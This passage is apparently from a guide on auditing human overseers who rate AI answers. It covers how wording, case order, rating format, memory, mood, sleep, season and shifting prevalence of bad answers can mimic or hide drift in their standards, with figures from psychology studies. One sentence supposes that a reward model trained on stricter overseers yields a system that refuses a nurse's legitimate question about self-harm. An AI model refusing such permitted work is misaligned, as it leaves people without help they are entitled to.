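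The choice of moral term made no detectable difference to judgments of deceit or moral luck (a drunk driver who does or doesn't hit someone), or to the comparison of a theft with public sex. It made some difference to judgments of victimless and disgusting behaviour, but O'Hara and colleagues stress that these differences did not move average ratings across the midpoint. People might rate incest as less blameworthy than wrong, for instance, but they disapproved either way. The researchers conclude that studies using different moral terms are comparable. They admit that their design may have favoured this conclusion, since everyone judged very varied stories in the same sequence of blocks. *It's not right but it's permitted*, a later paper, describes the evidence on whether moral terms are interchangeable as mixed.

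Such effects matter more to an auditor than to a psychologist comparing studies. A new word that makes an overseer slightly more lenient affects many cases in the same direction, so, like a session effect, it does not average out. An auditor should therefore keep the instructions, the scale labels and even harmless-looking phrases unchanged. She should also store the exact text of each AI answer, because an updated system may answer the same question differently later.

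### Order effects and expertise

The case that comes just before another can matter as much as the wording. The footbridge dilemma is one version of the trolley problem. In another, a bystander diverts the runaway trolley from the five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. For Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the two versions were one of several pairs of cases to present in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share in each group who rated diverting the trolley and pushing the person the same:

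| Group | Diverting came first | Pushing came first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the diversion more harshly to match. Judgments of the push were steadier and often didn't rise to match those of the diversion. The differences between the groups were well within chance, so there was no sign that training in ethics made people steadier. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal review of experiments on irrelevant influences, lists fairly large samples of 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics.

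Three years later, the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, ran a study that was more likely to reveal any effect of expertise. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees judged trolley cases and disasters modelled on the disease problem. The researchers told half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This half spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others.

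Training in philosophy made no detectable difference to the effects of order or wording. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating for diverting the trolley was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from mildly good to very slightly bad. In the disaster scenarios, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when they read how many would die and 32% when they read how many would be saved, compared with 83% and 43% of other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman write that they found this surprising, and they warn against reading much into comparisons between the smaller subgroups of philosophers.

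The participants may have been answering sensibly. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong for the second disaster each person read, and weaker among experts who knew the intended meaning. An auditor needn't settle this dispute, because a new wording can change overseers' verdicts without any drift, whether they are irrational or are responding to a real difference in meaning.

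In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, researchers who later tested five biases in laypeople and moral philosophers treat it as unsettled whether expertise removes such effects. Philosophers were again susceptible to the disease wording, but they may have been less susceptible than laypeople to the other four biases. An auditor still can't assume that experienced overseers are immune, and controlling the order of the cases takes little effort.

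Some cases are more sensitive to order than others. O'Hara and colleagues found order effects in only two of their six groups of stories, the trolley problems and the disgusting behaviour. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order affects judgments of an action only if people normally find it acceptable and it comes immediately after one they find unacceptable. Their own experiment largely confirmed this. The informal review similarly describes people as willing to make later judgments stricter but not laxer. The 2015 data don't quite fit, since people rated pushing someone slightly less bad after the diversion (5.2) than when pushing came first (5.5), though the larger shift was still towards stricter judgments.

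Asking overseers which considerations they relied on is worthwhile, but the auditor has to keep the wording and position of that question constant too, because the order of cases may affect the principles people endorse as well as their verdicts. Philosophers who had judged the diversion first were more likely to endorse the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect (62%, against 46% of those who had judged the push first). Schwitzgebel (2015) reads this as people adjusting a principle to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced. But the effect did not appear in the 2015 experiment, where the shares were 59% and 62%. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2018) tested whether people's views on which features of a case matter morally resist framing better than their verdicts do. He concludes that the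 burden of proof is now on those who think such views are problematically sensitive, though he doesn't claim a strong defence.

### Rating one answer or comparing two

Rating AI answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs can produce opposite rankings. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of reversal in six studies with 719 people in total. The studies compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated direct killing as worse when they judged the actions separately, but indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side.

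The reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks, so it wasn't due to differences between groups. A plausible explanation is that directness stands out in a single case, while the number of lives saved is hard to weigh without another number to compare it with. Landy and colleagues think their results support the view that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment, to suit the task.

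They found another reversal with matching, in which people typically supply the value that would make two options equally good. Participants more often favoured direct killing to save many in matching than when they chose between the actions or rated them. The method of asking can therefore change the ranking even when people see both actions.

Suppose an overseer rates AI answers one at a time in March and compares them in pairs in June. A frank answer that scored below a cautious one in March might win the comparison in June, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the overseer had become more permissive. Smaller changes to the form matter too. Adding an "about the same" button lets her avoid choosing in close cases, so reversals will probably fall even if she is as inconsistent as before.

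### A new form that looks like drift

Rewording a question can mislead an audit. In an invented example, the March form asks, "Should the system be allowed to give this answer?" By June the developer has changed this to "Should the system be forbidden to give this answer?" to match the wording of a new policy. "No" in March and "yes" in June both count as rejecting the answer. O'Hara and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Holleman (1999) in which people were reluctant to forbid things but readily declined to allow them, so the new form should produce fewer rejections.

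Take the 0-to-100 scale with its cut-off at 50 again, and the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 10 points). She judges 100 repeat cases. Her lasting disposition is 60 on half of them and 40 on the other half, and it doesn't change. Suppose that the word "forbidden" lowers every total by 5 points. On average, this is what the auditor will find:

| | Same wording in both months | New wording in June |
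|---|---|---|
| Rejections in March | 50 | 50 |
| Rejections in June | 50 | 38 |
| Changes from rejecting to accepting | 13 | 20 |
| Changes from accepting to rejecting | 13 | 8 |
| Net shift towards accepting | 0% | 12% |

The total number of changes is almost the same (about 27 with the same wording and 29 with the new wording), so the overseer looks no more inconsistent than usual. But the changes no longer balance. The net shift, the changes in one direction minus those in the other as a share of all repeat cases, is 12%, which looks just like growing leniency. With 1,000 repeat cases, the auditor would expect about 204 changes one way and 83 the other, and would be even more confident in the wrong conclusion that the overseer had become more lenient.

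The auditor can catch the mistake by temporarily keeping the old form in use alongside the new one. If she randomly assigns half the June cases to each wording, the cases with the old wording will show no net shift beyond chance, while those with the new wording will show a shift of about 12%. She can then attribute the difference to the form and use June as the starting point for later audits with the new wording. If the developer dropped the old form before anyone ran the two together, the March answers are of little use for detecting modest drift.

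### When the overseer recognises the case

Keeping everything the same creates the opposite difficulty. An overseer who remembers a case may also remember her answer and repeat it, out of habit or a wish to look consistent. If she does this on a share *k* of the repeat cases and judges the rest afresh, then

*observed disagreement = (1 − k) × real disagreement*.

Suppose an overseer would contradict herself on 20% of cases if she remembered none of her earlier answers. If she remembers and repeats 40% of them after a week, the auditor sees only 12% disagreement and sets the noise floor too low. If she remembers and repeats only 5% after three months, disagreement rises to 19%. The increase comes entirely from forgetting, but an auditor could easily mistake it for a change in her judgment. Recall can also hide drift if she repeats an old verdict that she would no longer reach on her own.

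Earlier answers seem to affect later ones, at least within minutes. In the 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, each person read about one disaster in terms of lives saved and a similar one in terms of deaths. Choices on the second disaster were more evenly split than those of people who read the same wording first, possibly because some participants noticed the similarity and stuck to their earlier choice.

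Researchers who repeat cases have tried several ways of making them harder to recognise:

| Method | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the characters' names | Sacrificial dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | The story may still be memorable |
| Swap the two options between left and right and shuffle their features | Kidney patients (Boerstler and colleagues) | Suits lists and pairs better than continuous text |
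| Mix repeat cases with others, or filler cases | Kidney patients (Boerstler and colleagues) | Takes more of the overseer's time |
| Wait a few days and repeat the case unchanged | Chatbot answers (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Relies on forgetting |

Changing the names in a dilemma doesn't change the moral problem, but a story about pushing a large man off a footbridge is still easy to recognise. Some participants in that study probably recognised the dilemmas, and if they did, the 14% reversal rate is too low. They can't have remembered all their answers, since half of their exact ratings changed within a week. But someone who forgets whether she chose 5 or 6 may still remember that she was against the action, which is enough to prevent a reversal.

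Repeated cases were easier to disguise in the kidney studies, because a patient described by five features is hard to remember and shuffling the features doesn't change the information. Filler cases, which made up most of each session, also helped hide the repeats. This method suits working overseers, because an auditor can hide ten repeat cases among several hundred routine ones without adding much to anyone's workload.

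Rewriting the case more thoroughly is riskier. If the auditor turns a worried parent into a nurse, or replaces "self-harm incidents" with "injuries", she may change what the overseer is judging. Some answers will then change because of the rewriting, and she will overestimate the noise floor. When overseers are judging AI output, it is safer to keep the system's answer word for word and change only incidental details in the user's question, such as a name or a town.

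The auditor can also test a disguise before using it by giving people outside the team one of the two versions at random. If the average verdicts differ between versions, she should discard the disguise. If they don't, it may still push some individuals one way and some the other. Those shifts would cancel out in the average, which is also why comparing groups can't show how many individuals changed.

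Neither error is easy to remove, so it makes sense to measure both. In the one-week retest, the auditor can repeat a random half of the cases exactly and lightly disguise the rest. Suppose the overseer reverses 12% of the exact repeats and 18% of the disguised ones. Recall lowers the first figure and rewording raises the second, so the real rate probably lies between them. It could still be above 18% if she recognised many of the disguised cases. The auditor can ask her which cases she recognised after the last one, since asking earlier would make her look for repeats.

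### Randomised and counterbalanced order

An auditor can keep order effects from looking like drift by randomising or counterbalancing the order of the cases. To randomise, a computer shuffles the cases so that no kind of case systematically follows another. Any effect of the preceding case then becomes part of the noise. To counterbalance, the auditor places each case equally often before and after the cases that might influence it.

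Going by the trolley ratings, if a whole team judged the diversion before the push in March and after it in June, its average rating would rise from 3.2 to 4.2 with no drift at all. If half the team used each order in both months, the average would be about 3.7 both times. Each overseer should keep the order she started with, because otherwise individual members will appear to become stricter or more lenient even though the team's average holds steady.

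For a single overseer, then, using the same order in both sessions gives the cleanest comparison, though a familiar sequence may help her recognise the cases. The findings of Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the auditor shuffles the list but puts a bland, clearly acceptable filler immediately before every repeat case in both sessions. This prevents a repeat case from following something harmless in March and something outrageous in June.

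With counterbalancing, an auditor can even check for change without showing anyone the same case twice. The auditor divides the cases at random into two sets, A and B. Half of the overseers judge A in March and B in June, and the other half do the reverse. Overseers have no earlier verdict on a case to remember, so the auditor doesn't need to disguise it. Each set contributes equally to both months, so the mix of cases can't explain a rise in rejections in June. But this design shows only whether the team as a whole changed. To learn which overseers changed, or how often each of them reverses verdicts even without a change in standards, the auditor still has to give the same people the same cases again.

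## Mood, tiredness, time of day and season

An auditor can give an overseer the same form in March and June, but she may be rested in one session and worn out in the other. Psychologists have tested many such influences on moral judgment. Later experiments mostly failed to confirm the effect of disgust, and the average effect of mental load and hurry is close to zero. The evidence on ordinary moods, stress and lost sleep comes from a few small experiments. The finding with the most data is a seasonal cycle in the moral values that Americans endorse.

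### Disgust

Incidental disgust is disgust at something unrelated to the case, such as a foul smell in the room. For an overseer, the most likely source is the work itself, since disgust at a gory answer may carry over to the next case. Many researchers have claimed that incidental disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. On a case that divides people evenly, that means about 52% would condemn the act when disgusted and 48% otherwise. When they corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, the effect fell to −0.01. They regard even the uncorrected 0.11 as an upper bound, because in many experiments something other than disgust could have produced the difference.

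Tastes and smells had the strongest effects in the pooled studies. In 2011, Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and asked them how wrong the behaviour in six short stories was. The bitter drink appeared to make their judgments harsher. In *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories. According to FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online record of replications, every 95% interval included zero and some effects were in the opposite direction.

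Where experiments do find an effect, disgust may not be the cause. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely, especially when the offence was moderately serious, so discomfort might explain some of the earlier results. According to the introduction to *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), it is still unclear whether the effects replicate or are specific to disgust. Even so, an auditor has no good reason to expect a bad smell in the office to shift a team's judgments in one direction.

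### Moods, stress and lost sleep

Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed 53 articles and counted 36 factors that significantly changed how often people approved of sacrificing someone to save more lives. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations after he removed outlying results. These are some of the factors that could differ between an overseer's sessions:

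| Influence | Approval of the sacrifice | Size (standard deviations) | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood | rises | 0.39 | 5 | 604 |
| Sadness | falls | 0.21 | 2 | 239 |
| Stress | falls | 0.41 | 2 | 115 |
| Disgust | rises | 0.63 | 1 | 48 |
| Alcohol | rises | 0.63 | 2 | 102 |
| Mental load | falls | 0.34 | 6 | 1,218 |
| Time pressure | falls | 0.35 | 3 | 1,358 |

This list overstates how much verdicts shift with tiredness and mood in a typical session, partly because of which results get published. Nearly all the effects in the articles were statistically significant, and Klenk suspects that researchers tested other factors, or retested the same ones, and didn't report the failures. As with the wording experiments, there are also signs that small studies with weak results went unpublished. A review of such articles will list many significant factors even if many of them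 have little effect.

Most of the effects were also narrow. Only 16 of the 53 articles reported an effect on sacrificial dilemmas in general. The others reported an effect only in some dilemmas, mainly those in which someone has to harm a person directly, such as by pushing the man off the footbridge. An overseer who judges whether a chatbot was too frank about medication rarely faces a dilemma like that.

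Of the 35 rows in Klenk's table of factors, 20 concern the case or its presentation, such as the use of a foreign language or the order of the dilemmas, rather than the overseer's state. The auditor already holds those 20 constant. Some of the other 15, including alcohol and a raised serotonin level, are uncommon at work.

The average of 0.36 also leaves out direction. Good mood raised approval and stress lowered it, so their effects would partly cancel over a varied day. The direction is uncertain for a few factors. For example, a delay before answering lowers approval in Klenk's table but raises it in his text. An auditor therefore can't use the list to correct a stressed overseer's answers.

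Working overseers would probably mention lost sleep before any other influence, but Klenk's table has no entry for it. Killgore and colleagues (2007) kept 26 people awake for 53 hours and reported at least one large effect on their judgments. Cellini and colleagues (2017) tested 37 students and concluded that dream sleep during the day affected their emotions but not their choices in dilemmas. Neither experiment resembles a working day after five hours' sleep.

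### Mental load and hurry

Psychologists have tested mental load and hurry more thoroughly because an influential theory predicts their effects. According to the theory, quick, effortless thinking tends to produce judgments based on rights and duties, while slow, effortful thinking favours saving the greater number. Anything that hinders careful thought should then make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save five.

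Researchers hinder careful thought by having people memorise a pattern of dots while they judge, tiring them beforehand with a demanding task, or giving them only a few seconds to answer. They encourage it by telling people to think carefully or making them wait. Across 68 such studies with 14,003 participants, the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction (95% interval 0.00–0.12). On a case that divides people evenly, that is the difference between 51% and 49% giving a particular answer. Correcting for unpublished results changes the average effect to −0.02.

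None of the four methods (load, depletion, instructions and time limits) had an average effect clearly different from zero. Klenk's figures for load and time pressure were about 0.35, so most of that apparent effect disappears in the larger collection. The experiments may have failed to hinder people's thinking, but this explains only part of the result, because the average was still only 0.11 in studies where researchers checked that the method had worked, for instance by comparing response times.

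These experiments looked for a change in one direction. But a tired overseer might contradict herself more often while staying equally strict on average, which would raise the noise floor. An auditor can check this in the one-week retest by holding some pairs of sessions at the start of the workday and others at the end, then comparing the reversal rates.

### Time of day

The best-known research on time of day is about cheating. In four experiments, Kouchaki and Smith (2014) found that people lied and cheated less in the morning than in the afternoon. But Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) found that early risers cheated more at night and night owls cheated more in the morning.

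Someone who exaggerates her score for a few extra dollars at four in the afternoon may condemn such exaggeration as firmly as she did at nine in the morning, so these experiments don't show that an overseer's moral standards loosen during the day. They might still matter to an audit, because an overseer who is readier to cut corners in the afternoon may click through cases without reading them.

A developer can look for effects on judgment in its own records, because overseers produce far more ratings than laboratory studies do. Suppose a computer assigns routine cases at random to different hours, and an overseer rates 1,000 in the morning and 1,000 in the afternoon over many days. If she rejects about half, chance alone will rarely produce a gap of more than 4.4 percentage points between morning and afternoon (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000)). Random assignment matters because users may ask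 different questions at different hours.

### A seasonal cycle in moral values

Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analysed 232,975 responses to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that Americans gave on a public website between 2011 and 2020. Respondents endorsed loyalty, authority and purity most strongly around the end of March and September, and least strongly around the end of June and December. Care and fairness followed no consistent cycle. The researchers first noticed the pattern in the 2017 and 2018 data, then registered a prediction and tested it on eight more years. The pattern appeared in all of them except 2019.

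The cycle explains about 14% of the variation between weekly averages. This sounds like a lot, but a weekly average smooths out the differences between hundreds of people. For individuals, Hohm and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of only 0.08. Since a regular wave has a standard deviation of about 0.71 times its height, the height of this one is roughly

*0.08 / 0.71 = 0.11 standard deviations*

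above and below the midline, or 0.23 from peak to trough. An audit that compared late March with early July would catch almost the whole drop. If verdicts followed questionnaire scores exactly, the share of overseers who reject a chatbot's joke about a religious ritual might go from 54% to 46%, which the auditor could mistake for growing leniency. Verdicts on particular cases probably follow the scores only loosely, so the real change should be smaller.

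For a single overseer, a drop of this size would disappear in ordinary variation. If a score has a test-retest correlation of 0.75, which is typical for this questionnaire, the standard deviation of a person's change between sessions is

*√(2 × (1 − 0.75)) = 0.71*

or about three times the seasonal drop. The average change of 50 overseers varies much less, by about 0.10 (0.71 / √50), so a drop of 0.23 would stand out. Seasonal change is therefore mainly a problem for audits of whole teams.

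The main weakness of the evidence is that different people answered at different times of year. A further sample of 24,199 people from 2021 and 2022 had a larger share of women in spring, and of older and wealthier people in summer and winter. The seasonal cycle in this sample was weak enough to be due to chance before Hohm and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but clearer afterwards. The measured differences therefore don't seem to create the cycle. Unmeasured ones could, and only a study that follows the same people through the year can rule that out.

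The cause is also mostly unknown. Anxiety follows a similar schedule, but in Hohm and colleagues' statistical models it accounts for only about a tenth to a fifth of the cycle, depending on the measure. Canadians and Australians showed two peaks a year as well, at slightly different times. In the United Kingdom, endorsement dipped in summer but not in winter.

The finding that care and fairness don't share the seasonal cycle can help an auditor judge whether the season explains a change in verdicts. The season is a plausible explanation if a team becomes more lenient in July about insults to authority and sexual content but not about self-harm or discrimination, and a poor one if verdicts on self-harm shift just as much.

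### Large individual changes behind a small average

Most of the experimental averages are close to zero, but the session effect on a single overseer could still be large. Opposite changes in different people cancel out in an average, as they do when the wording changes.

In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (2014), Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues showed 26 students in Singapore a disgusted or a neutral face before each of 40 sacrificial dilemmas. On a four-point scale, the average acceptability of the sacrifice was 2.41 after disgusted faces and 2.40 after neutral ones. But disgusted faces raised ratings more among students who were more easily disgusted, according to a questionnaire (a correlation of 0.43), and tended to lower them among students with low sensitivity.

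This is weak evidence for a two-way effect. With 26 people, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.70. The published figures also don't fit together. An average change of 0.01 points and a test statistic of 1.71 imply a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for individual changes (0.01 × √26 / 1.71), or at most 0.06 if rounding hid part of the difference. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for the group's earlier experiment. Either a figure is misprinted or the students in the second experiment hardly changed.

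The same group reports a matching two-way pattern for dishonesty in a task with real money, in *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions*. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) reports no effect of disgust on unethical behaviour in three replications with 1,239 participants in total. This counts against a general effect, but not against opposite effects in different people.

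The same principle applies to stress. On the invented 0-to-100 scale, suppose that every case has a disposition of 50, that the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that stress raises half the team's totals by 6 points and lowers the other half's by 6. Out of 100 cases, a calm overseer would reject 50. Under stress, half the team would reject about 73 and the other half about 27, so the team average would still be 50. A researcher who compared stressed and calm groups would therefore find no average effect, but an auditor who compared one overseer's decisions in a calm March and a stressful June would find a net shift of about 23 percentage points.

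Several small influences can also add up. If ten independent influences each move an overseer's totals by a typical 2 points in either direction, their combined effect is typically about 6 points (√10 × 2). An experiment that varies only one of the ten would find only a small effect. An auditor therefore can't estimate the session effect from published averages, and needs the overseer's own answers from several sessions to calculate the smallest change that counts as drift.

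### What to fix, what to record and what to ignore

Holding a condition constant is worthwhile if it takes little effort, even when the evidence that it affects judgments is weak. It matters most for conditions that could otherwise differ systematically between March and June.

| Condition | What the auditor does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day and hours already worked | Fix for each overseer | Cheap, and prevents a rested March and a tired June |
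| Length of session, breaks and time limits | Fix | Keeps hurry and fatigue similar, though their average effects are near zero |
| Type of work just before the session | Fix | Prevents gruesome material from preceding only one session |
| Sleep, illness, stress and anxiety | Record | Overseers vary too much for the auditor to fix these |
| Date and major news | Record | May affect the whole team together |
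| Smells, drinks and everyday changes of mood | Ignore | Weak evidence for a consistent effect, and too many to track |

Each overseer should keep her own time slot, such as 9 a.m. for an early riser and 4 p.m. for a night owl. The room needs to be comfortable, but the auditor needn't measure its temperature.

The auditor can record an overseer's state by asking a few fixed questions after the last case, such as how many hours she slept and how stressed she feels compared with a normal day. Asking beforehand might affect her judgments. The auditor should also decide in advance which sessions to postpone, such as those after a night when the overseer got less than half her usual sleep. An auditor who saw the verdicts before choosing which sessions to drop could hide real drift or produce false signs of it.

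She shouldn't adjust the verdicts for the stress an overseer reports, either. Stress may shift verdicts in different directions for different people, and it may be part of the change she is looking for. If months of reading disturbing answers have left an overseer permanently exhausted, and the overseer now accepts answers they used to reject, that is drift, and adjusting for exhaustion would remove it from the results.

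To guard against seasonal change, the auditor can compare audits from the same time of year, such as one March and the next. The American data peak in both March and late September, so comparing those two would work almost as well. June and December audits would both fall on a low point in the United States, but not in Britain, which has no winter dip. A full year is therefore the safest interval for a team spread over several countries. Because that is a long time to wait if the overseers' standards are slipping, the auditor can run audits every three months and compare each with the one from the same quarter a year earlier.

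News events don't recur each year as seasons do. Suppose that in February of the second year, newspapers report that a teenager died after following a chatbot's advice. In March the whole team may judge answers about self-harm more strictly than it did the previous March, though the season is the same and the AI system hasn't influenced their views. The auditor can use a log of major events to spot this possibility, but to estimate how much of the shift the news caused, she needs a comparison group of people who follow the same news and judge the same cases but don't work with the system.

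## When the cases people see change their standards

The cases an overseer reviews can also change her standard, even if nobody argues with her. Such changes can push a whole team in one direction, and some may last.

### Stricter reviewers when violations become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments. In one, the researchers asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The researchers used earlier ratings from other people to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. One unethical proposal was to have people lick frozen human faeces.

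For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. By the end, the second group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the first group hardly changed. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. When examples of a concept become rare, people widen the concept to include things they used to leave out.

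Chance alone would be unlikely to produce this result, but the researchers show the size of the increase only as a curve, so an auditor can't get an expected shift in percentage points from it. They also compared different proposals that had similar ratings, whereas an audit repeats the same case.

The other experiments used coloured dots and faces. When blue dots became rare, people called more purple dots blue, even if the researchers had warned them, told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift reversed. The researchers tested warnings and payment only with dots, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that these don't help in general. An overseer with a written policy in front of her might resist the shift better.

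### The opposite effect with feedback

Research on visual search had found the opposite. When targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours on scans are rare, people usually become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, confirms this pattern. The reluctance grows with the size of the change in prevalence, and telling people whether each answer was correct makes it stronger.

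Feedback may explain much of the conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested this in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). People reliably became more reluctant to name the rare category when they got feedback after every answer, and tended to widen the category, though less reliably, when they got none. Someone who keeps answering "no" and hears that she is right learns that the category is rare. Without feedback, she can't tell whether the category is rare or she is saying "no" too often.

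Attempts to reproduce the widening have had mixed results. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes it as robust for colours and sounds when people get no feedback and don't know how common the targets are. Of three face-matching studies, however, one found a shift of this kind, one found a small shift and one found none. In the paper's own experiments, novices and medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells. When these cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, but changed little or not at all if they didn't.

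The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to experiments in which it appeared when people judged women's body size but not men's, and they question whether it is a general feature of human judgment. In FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a researcher has nominated the original paper for replication with new data.

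An overseer's moral verdicts have no answer key, but a supervisor's corrections may work as feedback. If so, an overseer without corrections might grow stricter as bad answers become rare, while one who keeps hearing that "acceptable" was right might grow more lenient and let the occasional bad answer through. Knowing in advance that targets are rare can have the same effect as feedback, so an announcement that the new system seldom misbehaves might also make overseers more lenient. These are conjectures, because the feedback experiments tested judgments of things like colours and cells, not moral verdicts.

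### How long the new standard lasts

The students judged all their proposals in one sitting, so their stricter standard may not have lasted beyond it. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) offers some evidence on how long such changes last. In an online contest, 803 people made over 300,000 judgments about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. They judged the images in blocks of 80, with or without feedback, and either 20% or 50% of the images in a block showed cancer.

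After a block with feedback, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next block if the first had contained few cancers, and more willing if it had contained many. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first half, and it did not clearly fade with longer gaps between blocks, which ranged from no delay to several days. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

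This suggests that a standard learned from feedback can last, while one that comes only from the mix of cases may not. But the second point was only weakly tested, because the mix had almost no effect without feedback. Albrecht and Spektor also leave open whether the change lasts or depends on the cases people have just seen.

A temporary effect can look permanent in an audit. If bad answers stay rare for months, the overseer's standard may shift every morning and return to what it was every evening.

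### An overseer whose AI system improves

Range-frequency theory offers one explanation of why a borderline answer looks worse when bad answers disappear. According to this theory, people judge a case partly by its position between the mildest and most severe cases they have seen, and partly by how many of those cases were milder. With equal weights,

*judged severity = ½ × position in the range + ½ × share of recent cases that were milder*.

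Suppose an answer lies halfway along the range of severity. In March, half of the recent answers are milder, so its judged severity is 0.50. By June the system has improved and 90% are milder, so the same answer's judged severity rises to 0.70 (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9).

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to add a few answers twice as severe as the previous worst. The borderline answer then falls to a quarter of the way along the range, and its score drops to about 0.58. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari in which widening the range this way reduced or removed the effect. Adding a few severe answers would take far less of an overseer's time than restoring the old mix. If only 4% of new answers are bad, the auditor would have to add 44 stored bad answers to every 100 new ones to bring the share back to a third.

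In an invented example, an overseer judges 1,000 answers a month, 300 of them borderline. The number of clearly bad answers falls from 300 in March to 40 in June. She rejects all the clearly bad answers in both months, but her rejection rate for borderline ones rises from 30% to 50%.

| | March | June, same standard | June, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly bad answers rejected | 300 | 40 | 40 |
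| Borderline answers rejected | 90 | 90 | 150 |
| Total rejected | 390 | 130 | 190 |

The developer sees rejections fall by about half, but they would have fallen by two-thirds if the standard had stayed constant. The reward model also learns to penalise borderline answers, so the next system may refuse to answer a nurse's question about self-harm. On 100 borderline repeat cases, the auditor would find a net shift of 20% towards rejection.

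Standards can also loosen. An overseer who moves to a team that provokes the system into harmful behaviour will see many more bad answers, and borderline ones may start to look mild. This could explain why the overseer in the running example rejected an answer in March and accepted it in June. To check, the auditor needs to know what share of each overseer's recent cases were clearly bad. Somebody outside the team should estimate this share using a fixed policy, because the overseers' own rejections reflect any change in their standards.

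### The case just before

The case a reviewer has just judged can have a similar effect within minutes. A mildly rude answer may seem harmless if the reviewer has just read a threat, but offensive if they have just read a recipe. Psychologists call this a contrast effect.

Levari and colleagues cite several studies of professionals who judge one case after another. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges were somewhat more likely to refuse an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one, and found similar patterns among loan officers and baseball umpires. They think the main cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end, although they can't rule out contrast with the previous case. Simonsohn and Gino (2013) studied ten years of business school interviews and concluded that interviewers avoid giving too many high scores on the same day.

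Some people repeat their judgments more over time rather than alternating too much. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. As the work went on, two of them more often gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as a sign of working on autopilot.

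A developer can check for both patterns in routine work. If a computer shuffles the cases, an overseer's rejection rate should be about the same after a rejection as after an acceptance. A lower rate after a rejection suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, and a higher one suggests autopilot.

### Rater drift in examination marking

Examination boards face the same problem when a marker gradually becomes harsher or more lenient, which they call rater drift. To detect it, a board can have senior examiners agree on scores for some scripts in advance and then mix these scripts into each marker's work. If a marker strays too far from the agreed scores, the board can retrain her or have someone else re-mark her recent scripts.

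An auditor of AI oversight can do the same with pre-scored answers. If an overseer is 2 points harsher than the panel in March and 8 points harsher in June, her standard has moved by 6 points. The original 2 points are a stable disagreement, not drift. The panel must not rescore the answers each quarter, or its own drift could hide the team's. It is also safer not to tell overseers how they did on each answer, since that feedback might change their standards.

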